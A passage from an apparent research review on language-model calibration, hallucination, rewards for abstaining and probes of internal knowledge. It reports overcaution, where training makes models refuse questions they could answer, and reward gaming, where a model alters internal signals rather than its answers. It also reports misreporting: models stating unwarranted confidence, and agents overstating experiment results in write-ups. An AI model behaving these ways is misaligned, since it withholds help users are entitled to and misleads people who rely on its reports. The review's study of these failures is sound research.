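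This is surprising, because pretraining scores only the next token. The explanation is similar to the argument for why training keeps δ small. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making that answer a little less likely on all such questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining makes the adjustments that are easy to learn.

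The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. It can probably do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when the answer depends on ten steps of arithmetic. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen base models to predict the distribution of the models' answers. The more accurate the add-on's predictions were, the better calibrated the model usually was.

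Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training, which does not use the cross-entropy loss. Many of the assistant models they tested were overconfident. The clearest evidence comes from Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained only on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization, which was badly miscalibrated. The loss of calibration that OpenAI saw in GPT-4's word probabilities therefore also appears in other models when researchers measure confidence in meanings. Preference training can also make confidence depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version.

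Writing out reasoning made models less well calibrated on mathematics problems. Base models became underconfident on grade-school problems because the most common answer was almost always right, even when it was only slightly more common than the others. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones, only 60% of the attempts agree. But a user who asks once also has only a 60% chance of getting the right answer, so 60% is the correct confidence for the answer she sees.

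These results are consistent with the finding that reasoning models are better at stating their confidence, because a model may often give different answers on different attempts and still judge each attempt fairly well once it has finished.

Collecting 50 answers to every question is too expensive for most products. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check uses the same idea but needs only two answers and a comparison.

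### Hedging words

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, so researchers have to turn these words into numbers to measure calibration. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of scoring "I am not very sure" as 0.3, either by a fixed rule or with the help of another model.

When models express confidence in words, how well it appears to match their accuracy depends on how those words are converted into probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank probability words in roughly the same order as people do, but attach different probabilities to them. A reader who assumes a model means by "unlikely" what a person would mean may therefore misjudge the odds, even if the model uses the word consistently.

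*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) converted GPT-4o's hedges into numbers, using a conversion fitted to language models, and measured their calibration. The hedges' average calibration error over three sets of questions was 0.131, close to the 0.124 and 0.153 for two measures based on word probabilities. Hedges did better on ordinary grade-school mathematics, with an error of 0.05 compared with 0.15 and 0.26 for the word probabilities. They did worse on a harder version of the test, with an error of 0.22 compared with about 0.07 for both other measures. A statistical correction reduced all three averages to 0.04 or less, so much of the error came from a mismatch of scales. A developer can make this correction using a set of answered questions, but someone reading a single reply cannot.

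Even if a model doesn't use "perhaps" as people do, it might still use the word with a consistent meaning. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026). They told models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To measure a model's internal confidence in each sentence, they collected more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then defined the meaning of "perhaps" for a given model and dataset as the average internal confidence of the sentences that contained it.

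These meanings were fairly consistent within a dataset. For GPT-5, the average predicted the internal confidence of new sentences with a typical error of 0.11 in the same dataset and 0.26 in a different one. Across the 13 models, errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 between datasets. The same hedge tended to go with higher internal confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, so the meaning of "probably" can change with the difficulty of the subject.

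Different hedges also had similar average confidences. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was between 8% and 29% of their mean. The two Gemini 3 models were at the low end, where a typical hedge would differ from a mean confidence of 0.80 by only about 0.06.

Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order across datasets, largely because Liu and Cohan had included plain statements in the ranking. When they left plain statements out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges at all, but usually not much from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

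Calibration studies can miss doubt that models express in words. Michael and colleagues' scoring required a number, so they discarded 54 replies containing phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure."

### Two senses of calibration

Kalai and Vempala proved that calibrated language models must hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues write that models trained to avoid hallucination "should be poorly calibrated". Yet many researchers, including some of these authors, recommend calibration as a way to reduce hallucination. These positions can both be right because they refer to different probabilities.

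Kalai and Vempala's theorem defines calibration by how often a model writes a statement. The statements that a calibrated model writes with a given probability must appear in ordinary text with about the same probability, on average. Calibration can also mean that the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right, which this definition doesn't cover.

Suppose a model's training text makes it 40% likely that somebody was born on July 3 and spreads the other 60% evenly over the rest of the year. A base model that is calibrated in the first sense names July 3 in 40% of its answers and other dates in the rest, stating each as plain fact. It would be wrong about 84% of the time, since it is right only when the date it happens to pick matches the true one. An assistant that always replied "July 3, but I'm only 40% sure" would be wrong 60% of the time, and its stated confidence would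 be exactly right. But because it always names July 3, a researcher who looked only at how often it wrote that date would call it badly overconfident.

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) call it a "category error" to expect a model's probability of giving an answer to match the probability that the answer is correct. Someone who wants to correctly predict as many tosses of a biased coin as possible, for example, should name the likelier side every time, even if it comes up only 60% of the time.

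Training a model to give its best answer every time raises the probability of that answer above its chance of being right. GPT-4 may therefore still have had the information it needed to express doubt, even though its word probabilities became less well calibrated. The poorer calibration does make those probabilities less useful to developers for detecting errors. It harms users if the model's wording also becomes too confident, which reward models encourage by scoring hedged answers lower.

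The same objection applies to agreement among repeated answers. A model that always replies "I think he was born on March 22, 1958" has perfect agreement, but its hedge may be justified. Liu and Cohan would count this as a mismatch between the hedge and the model's internal confidence. The objection probably doesn't explain all of their results, because internal confidence generally ranged from about 0 to 1 within each task, which shows that the models they tested did not simply repeat their best guesses.

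Wagner and Abend favor asking models to report probabilities, although they concede that these reports are often poorly calibrated. They think better training could fix this, because a model can report probabilities accurately without giving its best answer less often.

The hallucination theorem doesn't rule this out. A model that abstains on every birthday it hasn't learned is poorly calibrated in the first sense, but perfectly calibrated in the second if every date it gives is correct and stated with full confidence.

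## What happens when accuracy and doubt are put into the reward

If models guess because their training scores favor guessing, changing the scores should make them guess less. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this, mostly on small open models, by changing the reward a model gets for saying "I don't know", for a wrong answer or for its stated confidence.

### Making an error cost more than an abstention

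The simplest change is a three-way reward, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a two-way reward that gives −1 for anything other than a correct answer, including "I don't know".

The training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-way reward gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward gives abstentions 0, which is above the group's average, so they become more likely. If half the group is correct and half abstains, the average under the three-way reward is 0.5, and training makes abstention less likely. The same reward of zero can therefore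 encourage abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones.

Wei and colleagues trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on it and three other sets. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without documents to consult.

| Training | Correct, wrong without documents | Correct, wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1%, 53.1% | 37.7%, 54.1% |
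| Two-way reward | 36.7%, 63.3% | 52.2%, 47.7% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0%, 20.5% | 44.4%, 18.8% |

The two-way reward produced the highest benchmark accuracy and almost eliminated abstention. With documents, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 7.8 points relative to the two-way reward, but it also lowered the error rate by 28.9 points. That tradeoff is worthwhile if an error does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

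Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the rewards for correct and incorrect answers fixed. With abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, answering earns more than abstaining on average only if the answer has more than a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of being correct, respectively. As the abstention reward rose, the share of CRAG questions on which the model abstained rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and its error rate fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. These results strongly support the incentive explanation, because the model, data and algorithm stayed the same and behavior changed in the predicted direction.

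Imitation transferred less well to a new task than the three-way reward did. For comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had answered wrongly in all 256 attempts. When they then gave it grade-school mathematics problems, it abstained on 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, although the original model had solved 83%. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6%.

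### Raising the penalty

Stating the penalty in the prompt does not reliably have the same effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the option of abstaining and stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, though they got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. Some models did respond to the penalty on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested on obscure facts also responded to a stated penalty, but they remained overconfident.

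Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Trained without a penalty, the model got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and failed on the remaining 3%. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

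They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, training a separate model for each penalty.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

A one-point penalty for errors nearly halved them and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Further reductions in errors came with much larger losses of accuracy. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced errors by another 2.5 percentage points but reduced correct answers by 19, so the more cautious model is better only if avoiding one error is worth losing more than about 7.6 correct answers. These results may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose which version of each model to report using the same problems they tested it on.

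Abstentions also depended on chance. When the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, the researchers asked it again, up to 64 times. This raised its share of correct answers to 92.5%, and about four in five of the extra answers were right. A user who keeps pressing "try again" would often get a correct answer, but would also get some of the errors that the first abstention avoided.

### Following a stated confidence target

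Training a separate model for every penalty is impractical for a general chatbot. A single model that accepts an instruction such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" would be more useful. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained such a model after other researchers had tried and failed.

They traced that failure to a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose half a group is wrong and half abstains, and an abstention gets 0. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer gets −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so wrong answers end up with −1 and abstentions with +1. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer gets −9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The results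 are again −1 and +1, so the division has removed the difference between the two targets.

He and colleagues left out the division. This created a second problem, because the penalty rises to 99 points at a target of 99%, and a few such questions can dominate training. They therefore gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets as training went on. By the end, a target of 90% gave 0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. The ratio is still 1 to 9, so the confidence at which answering raises the expected reward has not changed.

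Across eight benchmarks, raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% increased the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% requested. On competition mathematics, the model responded to changes of one percentage point in the target, and at low targets it mostly withheld wrong answers.

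The method did much worse on SimpleQA's obscure facts. A larger, 30-billion-parameter model got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, only about 9% of its answers were right, judging by the reported shortfall from the targets. It made fewer errors than a model trained only for correctness because it abstained more, but it was hardly any better at picking the questions it could answer. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions often reflect missing knowledge, which leaves little basis for separating right answers from wrong ones. But users would want the model to admit when it lacks that knowledge.

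Their explanation may also be incomplete. Mohamadi and colleagues had trained one model with varying penalties, using a version of GRPO that already omits the division. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models. Part of the reason could be that large penalties dominated the training.

### Rewarding honest percentages

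Another approach lets the model answer every question but pays it for stating the right confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. The second term is the Brier score, so a confident error costs more than a hesitant one.

To see why honesty pays, let p be the true probability that the answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore

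p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability, p. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every reward for calibration has both properties. Suppose the Brier score were replaced by the logarithmic score, which adds ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, by giving its best answer and stating 50% confidence. It could earn zero by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The deliberately wrong answer would earn more on average whenever the model's chance of being right was below about 65%.

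Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the new reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 when only correctness was rewarded and 0.21 with the new reward. Much of the improvement carried over, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy is still large. The comparison also favors the new reward somewhat, because only that model had practised stating its confidence during training.

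Guo and colleagues used the same reward, written out separately for right and wrong answers. The share of their model's wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. In another experiment, they trained a model to insert a marker of uncertainty while reasoning. A correct answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. The share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but some of that gain probably came from formatting, since the original model often did not end with an answer in the required form.

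Rewarding p² gives the model little incentive to get better at hard questions. Improving from a 10% to a 20% chance of being right adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while improving from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving correctness more weight than calibration. With twice the weight, the expected reward becomes p + p², and improving from 10% to 20% adds 0.13.

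### Collapse into constant abstention

Che and colleagues' main finding is that penalizing errors can make a model refuse questions it could easily answer. If the training questions are hard enough, a model that answers all of them loses points on average, and it can stop the losses most quickly by answering less often. A model doesn't adjust this tendency separately for each question, so training on hard questions can also make it abstain on easy ones.

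The model then has trouble learning to answer again. When it answers with probability s, the training signal for changing that probability is proportional to s(1 − s). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. Developers often rely on the penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent such changes, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero as the model stops answering, so a developer who watches only that figure will think the model is steadily improving.

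The researchers demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They tracked 500 questions the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from about 100% to less than 1%, though it was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000, but they ran that experiment only once.

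The setup made collapse more likely than it would be in many products, because the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first word, before doing any reasoning. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because it used a penalty of 1 and probably easier training data. That may not be the whole explanation, since TruthRL's Qwen model, when tested without documents, began with many more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG. After training it abstained on about two-thirds of the questions but still got 24.9% right. One of Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models recovered quickly, with its abstention rate on easy puzzles falling from 97% after 80 steps to about 10% by step 300.

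As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, then applying a confidence threshold when people use it. The reported confidence still provides a training signal when it is low. In their experiments, though, a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test whether the model could express it in words.

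A poor answer checker can cause a similar collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with simple rules, errors fell to 3.6%, but correct answers disappeared too, and the model being trained abstained on nearly everything. This probably happened because the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering.

Faulty answer keys could do the same. Mohamadi and colleagues describe a problem in which Adrien earned $40,000, 30% more than Lylah, and both later got raises. DeepSeek-V3's response pointed out that the problem gave only Adrien's raise, 40%, and discussed abstaining, but then gave their combined new pay as $99,076.92. The researchers list this answer as wrong, yet it is correct if Lylah also got 40%. Training on many such cases would make a model less likely to rely on sound reasoning.

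Less extreme overcaution is also common. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the three-way reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions people had typed into Google. The model ended up abstaining on 83% of them, and its share of correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Their alternative rewards abstention only if none of the model's attempts at a question is correct. Otherwise, an abstention scores the same as an error. With this reward, Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% with the three-way reward.

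Their method is better if the penalty for an error is less than about 1.5 points, and worse if it is more. It also brings back some of the incentive to guess. If a single attempt in a group happens to be right, the model loses nothing by guessing instead of abstaining on that question, even if nearly all its other guesses were wrong.

### Questions that have no answer

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement training made models less likely to refuse mathematics problems that leave out necessary information, such as one that gives a train's speed and asks how long the journey takes without giving the distance. The ordinary reward explains this well, because a model trained only on problems that have answers is never rewarded for noticing that information is missing.

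Adding synthetic unanswerable mathematics problems to the training data restored some of the lost refusals. A model that can flag its own unreliable arithmetic may still fail to flag that a problem omits a necessary distance, so a developer probably needs both to penalize errors on answerable questions and to train on unanswerable ones.

### Long answers and hedging to please a judge

The three-way reward assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, but a page about a disease may contain 40 claims, two of them false. Rewarding the share of true claims encourages short answers, because one safe sentence scores 100%. Giving a point for every true claim and subtracting points for false ones encourages the model to say more, but also to pad its answers with trivial truths. A good reward also has to account for what an answer leaves out.

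*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tackles this problem for detailed image captions. A language model compares each caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. This lets the method count false claims and important omissions separately. When the researchers used a single overall score as the reward, false claims fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more. Claim-by-claim rewards gave a better balance between accuracy and completeness. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference captions, judged the captions during training and helped grade the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's preferences.

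The researchers also had to deal with hedging, because a model can avoid definite errors by writing that a sign is "possibly" red, or that it is red or orange. They told the judge to count such hedges as errors when the image is clear. They also reduced the reward when a caption contained too many vague phrases for its length. Only the first rule distinguishes justified from unjustified doubt. Applying a similar count to text answers could discourage hedges that readers need, as ordinary reward models already do.

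A judge can look at an image, but to check text it has to find evidence for each claim. Even a report whose individual facts are all correct can draw too strong a conclusion. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2026 that AI agents' write-ups of their experiments overstated the results. To penalize that, a checker would need the experiments' records as well as the report.

### Using signals from inside the model

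The reward can also use a model's internal signals. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1.41 points if this average is 90% and 1.05 if it is 30%. The reward for abstaining ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on how often the model's other attempts at the same question are right.

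Across two models and three sets of questions, the method reduced calibration error by an average of 30.8%. This is a limited test because the reward itself encouraged word probabilities to agree with correctness. Training could achieve that by changing the probabilities without giving the model better grounds for its answers. The design limits the benefit of doing so, because a wrong answer earns at most −1, however low its probability, which is always less than an abstention earns.

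The method also needs correct answers to train on. Internal signals would be more valuable if developers could use them in place of correct answers on questions that nobody has checked, but developers would then have less protection against a model that learned to change the signals instead of its answers.

### Whether the results hold for larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes. On CRAG with documents, the three-way reward cut the error rate from 45.1% to 21.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, from 27.1% to 18.2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 26.4% to 17.3% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The larger models gained less because they started with fewer errors. The 70-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across all four sets of questions stayed at about 51%.

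Changing the reward made the weaker Llama model more cautious, but did not give it GPT-5's knowledge. The trained Llama model's error rate averaged 21.0%, compared with 28.3% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 answered about 65% of questions correctly. GPT-5 therefore scores higher with a penalty of 1 point per error, and the Llama model moves ahead only if the penalty is about 2 points or more.

The three-way reward on short factual questions is therefore the best supported at larger scale. The confidence targets from He and colleagues worked at 30 billion parameters, but not on obscure facts. Che and colleagues saw the collapse in both models they tested, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and Damani and colleagues tested their confidence reward on a model of that size. Commercial models such as Gemini 4 Carbon now abstain on many questions they can't answer, which shows that large models can learn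 to do so. But we can't tell from their benchmark scores whether a change in the reward, better example answers or something else produced that behavior.

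## Whether hallucination is a failure to elicit knowledge or a limit of ability

Rewarding a model for "I don't know" answers helps only if something inside the model distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. A hallucination is an *elicitation failure* if the model has the right answer, or a usable sign that it lacks one, but its output shows neither. If the model has neither, the hallucination comes from a *capability limit*.

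If hallucination is a failure to elicit knowledge, researchers should be able to find the answer, or a sign that the model doesn't know it, inside the model, and better incentives should bring it out. If the limit is ability, they should find neither, and rewarding abstention should make the model abstain more often but no more selectively. The evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. When Zong and colleagues offered points to GPT-5 mini for abstaining and reminded it to be truthful, it declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right. But the model that He and colleagues trained to follow confidence targets was hardly any better at choosing which of SimpleQA's obscure questions to answer.

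Lacking an answer is also different from failing to recognize that one lacks it. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and by how certain it is of its reply. The table shows what might help in each case.

| | Unsure of its wrong answer | Sure of its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the right answer | More reasoning may find it | Rewording the question may find it, but the model has no reason to try |
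| Lacks the right answer | The model could abstain or search | Only an outside check will catch the error |

### Probes that detect errors

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers (2,304 in Google's small Gemma 2 2B). Researchers can collect these numbers while a model answers questions, then train a *probe*, a small separate classifier, to predict from them whether each answer is right.

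Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did this for four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Probes worked better on the numbers at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", than on those at the end of the sentence. With Mistral's assistant model, a probe at the answer reached an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best measure based on word probabilities reached 0.75. On mathematics problems the figures were 0.92 and 0.71. Llama's word probabilities were more informative, so its probe added less on trivia, reaching 0.83 compared with 0.79 for word probabilities.

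A probe placed at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, still scored 0.76 on trivia. Some sign that the answer may be wrong is therefore available early enough for the model to abstain.

This is good evidence that models often contain information about their own errors that their answers don't show. It is weaker evidence that they also contain the right answers, because a probe could do well just by recognizing the kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong. Testing for the right answer requires a probe to choose between several answers to the same question.

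### Answers a model recognizes but rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues collected 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, and by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of trivia questions. The gains were largest where the model did not favor the right answer and so had the most room for improvement.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by asking three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and collecting 1,000 answers to each. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's probability of writing the answer, from asking the model whether the answer is true, or from a probe.

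For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the right answer first in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

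On average across the three models, the probe showed 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on the models' outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on right answers that the models gave readily and wrong answers drawn from less likely replies. If it had only learned to favor likely answers, those unproduced right answers would have ranked near the bottom.

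Most of the models' errors on the questions in the same experiment look like missing knowledge. Their usual answers were right 21.2% of the time, and letting the probe choose from 1,000 answers raised this only to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list wherever it was missing, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time, so it removed only about one in seven of the original errors. A better probe might have removed more.

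### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the internal signal and checking whether the answer changes.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It found one feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that is active on names the model can recall facts about, and another that is active on names it can't. For example, "Yellow Submarine" activates the first and "Turquoise Submarine" the second. Both features respond to the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities.

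The researchers then asked the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B about 100 unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question, and removing its influence made the model decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. Larger models showed the same pattern less strongly. The features came from the base model, so later training seems to have used an existing signal.

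That signal did not always show in the model's answers. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned toward "yes" even for names it couldn't recall anything about. This is a clear elicitation failure, because the signal affected whether the model declined a question, yet the model gave the wrong answer when asked directly.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Recognizing the name Michael Jordan suppresses them, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays. The features stay active for the invented name Michael Batkin, and the model apologizes. But when the researchers gave the model plain text about Batkin to continue, outside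 the conversation format, it wrote that he plays pickleball.

The mechanism can also fail, because recognizing a person's name is only a rough sign of knowing what he wrote. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for a familiar name were active and weakened the ones that would have led it to decline. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the familiar-name features, the model eventually declined.

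These explanations are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to push the features far beyond their normal strength to change an answer. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

Probing experiments need access to a model's internal numbers, so most used small open models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found a way to test commercial models from the outside. For 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they checked separately whether 13 models had stored each fact and whether the models could recall it.

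To test storage, the researchers gave a model the passage leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to supply the missing name or date without reasoning first. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a question in the other might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model attempted each question eight times and passed if most of its gradable answers were right.

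GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and even with reasoning they failed on 11–12%. Facts from rarely visited pages were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of these and 99.5% of facts from popular pages. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones.

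Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model needed to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but it had to answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. The long passage may also have helped some models guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out guessable facts. Two other results suggest that the gap is real. Models that struggled with reverse questions did as well on them as on the others when they could choose from four answers. When allowed to reason, the commercial reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall, compared with only 5–20% of those they had not stored.

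The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Capacity therefore severely limits small models, while the largest models mostly fail at recall, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Developers probably give Wikipedia a prominent place in training, so these figures are weak evidence about facts such as the birthdays of private citizens or the details of an unpublished court case.

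### Errors made with confidence

Incentives to abstain work only when a model is uncertain, and models make some errors with confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident wrong answers to questions a model could otherwise answer correctly. They first selected questions that the model answered correctly six times out of six. Then they added text before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the model now answered incorrectly.

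They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and the agreement in meaning among repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above that threshold. With the child's request, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 50%. About a fifth of the assistant version's errors had a probability of at least 90%.

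The other added text described two students taking a test and said it was better to guess than to leave a blank. Some of the errors with this text may come from the model imitating a mediocre student. But such imitation can't explain the errors with the child's request, and many questions produced confident errors with both texts. For Mistral's assistant model on trivia, the overlap was 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen sets of errors.

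Confident errors of this kind are failures to elicit knowledge, since the model had the right answer available, but rewarding it for abstaining when unsure would not prevent them. Simhi and colleagues found that three methods of filtering out uncertain answers missed many of them.

They did not test whether a probe would have caught these errors. *PARALLAX* (2026) suggests that one might. On two tests, word probabilities barely distinguished false answers from well-supported ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51. On another test, DRIFT and SAPLMA, two detectors that read a model's internal states, averaged about 0.88 across twelve models. But five other internal detectors did little better than guessing, so a published method of this kind can't be assumed to work.

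Orgad and colleagues found that the mistakes a model makes most consistently are the hardest to detect from its internal states. A probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept repeating the same wrong answer.

### Probes on new subjects

If models had a single internal signal for "this is false", a probe trained on trivia should also detect errors in mathematics. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten sets of questions and tested them on the others. Most probes did better than chance on the other sets, but they rarely did better than the model's word probabilities, which can be used without a probe. The exceptions mostly involved pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found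 that detectors trained in one domain don't work in others.

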